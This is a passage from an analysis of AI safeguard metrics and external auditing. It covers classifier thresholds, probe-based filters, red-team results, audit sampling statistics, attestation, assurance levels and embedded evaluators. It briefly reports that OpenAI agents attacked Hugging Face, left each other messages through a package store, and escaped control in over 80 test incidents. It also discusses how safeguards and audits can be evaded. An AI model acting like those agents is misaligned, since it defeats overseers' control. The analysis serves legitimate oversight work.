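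A company can reduce the number of flags by raising a classifier's threshold, so fewer flags don't prove that the classifier has improved. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give the recall before and after. If recall fell from 99% to 98%, twice as many harmful requests would get through, and users would notice only that the model had become more helpful.

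The balance also shifts as models improve, because a missed request can do more damage and Anthropic has reason to flag requests it would previously have let through. The company chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, although it says the new safeguards still produced fewer false flags than Fable 5's had at launch.

### A new kind of filter

An additional filter can add more protection than the previous one if it works differently from those already in place. Cunningham and colleagues built one that uses the internal activity of the model it guards. As the model reads a question and writes an answer, a simple calculation called a linear probe checks that activity for patterns associated with harmful content. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model already produces this activity. In the researchers' example, it takes about 377,000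 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

In a test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe was nearly as good as the better of two separate classifiers. Its scores were also less correlated with that classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Adding the probe to the better classifier therefore helped much more than adding the other classifier, even though the probe used less compute.

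Anthropic's final system also saves compute by checking in two stages. The probe watches all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores. Since the first stage only passes requests on, it can afford many more false alarms than a filter that refuses them outright. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Compute used by the safeguard (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers | Live requests refused |
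|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the old pair of safeguards added about a quarter, as the 2025 classifiers did. Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate by running it alongside live traffic in December 2025.

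The final system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it is stronger. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. If it were no stronger than the old pair, there would still be about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more harmless traffic than the two systems before it. Red-teamers in the reward programme never found a method that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but more skilled attackers outside the programme found one that worked against the version without the probe.

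Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a less capable model. In tests of two methods of disguising requests, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A count of successful attacks doesn't measure this loss, so it can understate a safeguard's effect.

### When a small gain is worth it

Diminishing returns are a poor reason to stop adding safeguards if a single failure could be disastrous. Suppose each harmful request that gets through in the service with a billion requests a day has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe. The risk of a catastrophe over a year is then about 31% at 90% recall, 3.6% at 99% and 0.36% at 99.9%.

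The last step reduces the risk by only 3.2 percentage points and adds about 80 million false flags a day. If each flag costs a user ten cents' worth of time, the total is $2.9 billion a year. The step is worth taking against a catastrophe that would cost more than about $90 billion, such as a severe pandemic, but almost never against ordinary computer crime. A company can therefore reasonably set much stricter thresholds for biology than for hacking, even if its classifiers are equally accurate in both.

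Small improvements also count for more when an attacker needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. In a simplified version with ten steps that all need a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If a better filter lowers the chance at each step to 50%, the overall chance falls to about 0.1%, a sixfold reduction.

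Repeated attempts help less here than in the earlier calculation, because someone without expertise often can't tell which of several answers is correct. But the model assumes the steps are independent. An attacker with one method that works on nearly every question gets through all ten steps almost as easily as a single step, which is why Anthropic's red-teaming focuses on finding such methods.

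## What an audit can establish

Most figures on how well safeguards work come from the companies that built them. An outside auditor can check these figures, but only by examining a small part of what a company does. How much a clean result proves depends on how the auditor chose that part.

### How many records to check

Larsen and Dean propose compute disclosures that include 30 randomly chosen projects. The formula for spot checks on network traffic, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also shows how much an auditor could learn from these projects, where n is the number of draws and f is the mislabelled share of the compute that the company did not count as capabilities R&D.

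| Share of this compute that is mislabelled | Chance that 30 draws include a mislabelled project | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Thirty projects are enough to expose careless or large-scale mislabelling, but a company that mislabels 2% has a better than even chance that none of the mislabelled projects will be drawn. With a new report every two weeks, though, five reports would contain 150 draws, so a company that kept mislabelling 2% would probably have at least one mislabelled project drawn within ten weeks.

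A reader still has to recognise a misleading description when one is drawn, and the company writes the descriptions. If readers recognise only half of the misleading ones, the number of draws needed when 2% are misleading doubles to 299. If the company's wording fools every reader, more draws won't help.

A clean sample can also miss violations. If a fraction f of the compute is mislabelled, the chance that n draws turn up no false records is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on f of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 clean draws, up to about 10% of the compute could still be mislabelled. If a company declares 15% of its compute as capabilities R&D and the sample covers the other 85%, the real share could be as high as 23%. After a year of clean reports, or 780 draws, the limit on mislabelling falls to about 0.4%, assuming that readers recognise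 every mislabelled project.

The rule of three works only for random samples. An auditor who picks the 30 most suspicious projects may be more likely to catch cheating, but if all 30 are clean, the auditor can't use the rule to put an upper limit on how much cheating remains undetected.

### Following a hunch

Auditors usually follow their suspicions and stop when they have found something or run out of time. Conventional statistical tests aren't valid when cases are chosen and testing is stopped this way. Someone who recalculates such a test after every case, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, will eventually find fault even with a good system.

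Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe a method that lets an auditor choose each case in the light of the last one and check the result as often as they like. It treats the audit as a series of bets. In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its filter is right at least 90% of the time on every common type of request. The auditor suspects that the figure for requests in one language is only 70%, and starts with a stake of 1. Each correct decision by the filter multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each mistake multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the filter is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

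0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1

so the auditor can't expect to gain, whichever type of request they try next and whenever they stop. If the filter is better than that, they can expect to lose. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who waits for 20 before declaring a failure therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false accusation. If the filter really is right only 70% of the time, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 20 cases on average.

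Declaring a pass takes longer than declaring a failure. A filter that has done well so far may still have a weakness the auditor is about to find, so the auditor has to set a minimum number of cases in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the auditor reaches this minimum, no valid test is more likely to pass a good system than to wrongly pass a bad one. Stopping early therefore saves work mainly on systems that fail.

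The researchers tried the method on a simulated AI system that answered science questions and had been made worse at chemistry, particularly at higher levels. Their auditor was a program that used each answer to choose where to look next. It found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed plan, which often passed the faulty system. With the weakness known from the start, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases. The researchers also tested a real system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. This system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The threshold was 83%, so an audit based only on the average would have passed it. The auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

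The frequent passes given by fixed-plan auditors are a reason to read audit reports with caution. Those passes were statistically valid because they meant only that this auditor, with this plan, had found nothing. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass is evidence that a system has no serious weak spots only if the auditor would eventually have found one if it existed. They leave measuring an auditor's skill to future work.

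### Whether the audited system is the one in use

A good audit is of little use if the company then runs a different system from the one audited. Gallagher describes a possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

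An audit can also become misleading when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. For example, a company may give the model a new tool, relax a filter's threshold or send some users to a different model.

Attestation can reveal some of these changes. When a machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier who knows the hash of the audited version can check whether the machine loaded that version.

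In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on a standard for such evidence, called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links the software an AI agent ran to the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. The standard combines existing formats so customers can check records from different cloud providers in the same way. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing for AI, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. Developers downloaded its reference library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but downloads are a poor measure of how many companies use it.

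OPAQUE (2026) presents TRACE as a way to prove what agents "actually did", which it can do in a narrow sense. If the hardware is sound, a signed record proves that a particular program ran on a particular machine with a particular policy in force. It doesn't prove that the policy works. OPAQUE cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to adopt TRACE, but OpenAI's agents had left each other messages through a package store they were allowed to use. A policy that permitted the store would probably have permitted the messages too, though a record of every request would have helped investigators afterwards.

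The record also doesn't show whether anything else ran. If 9,500 of a company's 10,000 machines produce valid records, the other 500 could be doing anything. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a company adopted a safeguard, but it shows how widely the safeguard is used only if someone has also counted the machines. It is not evidence that the safeguard works.

### How much deception an audit can withstand

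The more a company wants to mislead an auditor, the more access the auditor needs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this basis in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates reflect what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss | When feasible |
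|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months of access to key systems, sample logs, compute records and staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models, with the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
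| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several separate teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. But they openly state the limits of the lower levels, including that an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest.

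That assumption is reasonable for checking whether a company tested a model as it said it did, but much less so for verifying a cap on research compute, because a cap gives the company a strong incentive to hide research. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. They expect an auditor to detect large undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3, and only with adequate compute accounting. Verifying a cap therefore seems to require an audit that nobody could yet perform when they wrote.

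An auditor can still learn something when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to count a refusal against the company unless it has a good reason.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out much earlier in development.

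In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

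Anthropic has gone further towards keeping this promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

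Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits to METR. There are good reasons to protect customer data, but without it METR would have trouble checking whether compute Anthropic declared as customer inference really served customers. Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

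The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November are narrower than Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company investigating whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. Their access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees they can meet, though Apollo can suggest names. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

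In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't amount to employee-level access. I think he is right. An employee can ask a colleague an awkward question and follow up on the answer. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful because readers at least know that something is missing.

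Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

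### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic has said that evaluators should be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. Its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as another evaluator is harder to reconcile with this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

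A company that selects its auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness, independently of the others. If the company hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can try all three in private and publish only the most favourable report, its chance is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The published report would contain no false statement. Readers would need to know about the other two.

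Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. From AAL-3 upwards, they also propose that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

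OpenAI and Anthropic currently choose their own evaluators. A nonprofit that funds its own work can criticise more freely than a contractor, but it may still soften a report if it wants the company to invite it back.

### What the law requires

An auditor's findings matter more if a company that fails the audit faces consequences. Governments have mostly required companies to write a safety policy and follow it.

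| Rule | Published policy | Adherence to it | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | Required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required | Required | Not required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar duty for signatories | Similar duty for signatories | Not required |

The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, goes a little further. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but doesn't set a figure for how much a safeguard must achieve.

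Gallagher's main criticism is that companies write the policies themselves and no independent party checks whether they follow them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. It was much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. The framework requires so little that an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic follows it.

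Even a precise rule can fail if the company interprets it. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. An auditor could quickly confirm the score, but someone with authority would have to decide what the promise covered.

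The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If 2% of the compute is mislabelled, an audit of 30 draws has a 45% chance of finding a violation, so the expected fine is at most $450,000. That would hardly deter a company that would lose many times more by delaying a release, although bad publicity might.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want the companies to write them either. In the United States, a nonprofit board sets accounting rules for companies under the supervision of a federal regulator, and AI could have a similar arrangement.

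Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add a legal duty for a company to have an independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. This would give the public better evidence of whether safeguards work, but the company would still not have to prove any particular effect.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied on older, general laws rather than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that its way of developing and testing models is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

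Neither claim depends on what OpenAI wrote in a safety framework under SB 53. To show that OpenAI misled people, the state has to compare what the company told them with what it did. The nuisance claim comes closer to testing the effect of OpenAI's practices, because it concerns the danger they created. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to weigh that danger against the social value of the testing. But such a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it can't replace a check beforehand.

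The complaint also contains a rare measurement of how much companies leave out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many as OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Not all of the 80 were attacks, and the true number could be higher because OpenAI reported them itself.

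The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more than the penalties.

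OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the attack. That defence has some merit, but if the companies that publish most about their failures are the easiest to sue, others may publish less. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because staying silent would also carry a legal risk. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

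### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. A small developer could struggle to pay for AAL-1. The supply of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money, since only a handful of small organisations have done most of the work so far.

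Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, as it is for compute disclosures. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which "clean teams" examine a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could use them. Auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers. They could also run tests inside secure chips so that neither side sees the other's data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on small systems that were not in commercial use.

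These methods prevent secrets from leaking through the auditor. They help the public less, since it sees only the redacted version, as with METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment. A company could reduce this problem by showing the full report to a regulator.

The objection I find most persuasive is that a weak audit may leave people worse off than no audit. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

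Random sampling answers part of Krell's objection, since checking 149 randomly chosen jobs gives nearly the same assurance whether there are 10,000 jobs or ten million. If each job took one person a day to investigate, six people could finish in five weeks. But Krell is right about what sampling can't find, such as a system nobody listed or a risk nobody thought to look for. Six people also can't watch a company continuously while designing their own tests.

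How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on the audit's chance of catching a violation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding one, and an honest company always passes. If an audit that catches 45% of violations finds nothing, the chance that the company is hiding one is still 12%, compared with about 1% if the audit catches 95%. In both cases the auditor might write the same sentence, "We found no evidence of a violation", so auditors should also publish an estimate of what the audit would have caught. One way to get this estimate is to plant some false records, with the agreement of a few senior people, and count how many the audit team finds.

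Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stop being true. If a company relaxed a filter's threshold in June, the clean result from May would no longer count.
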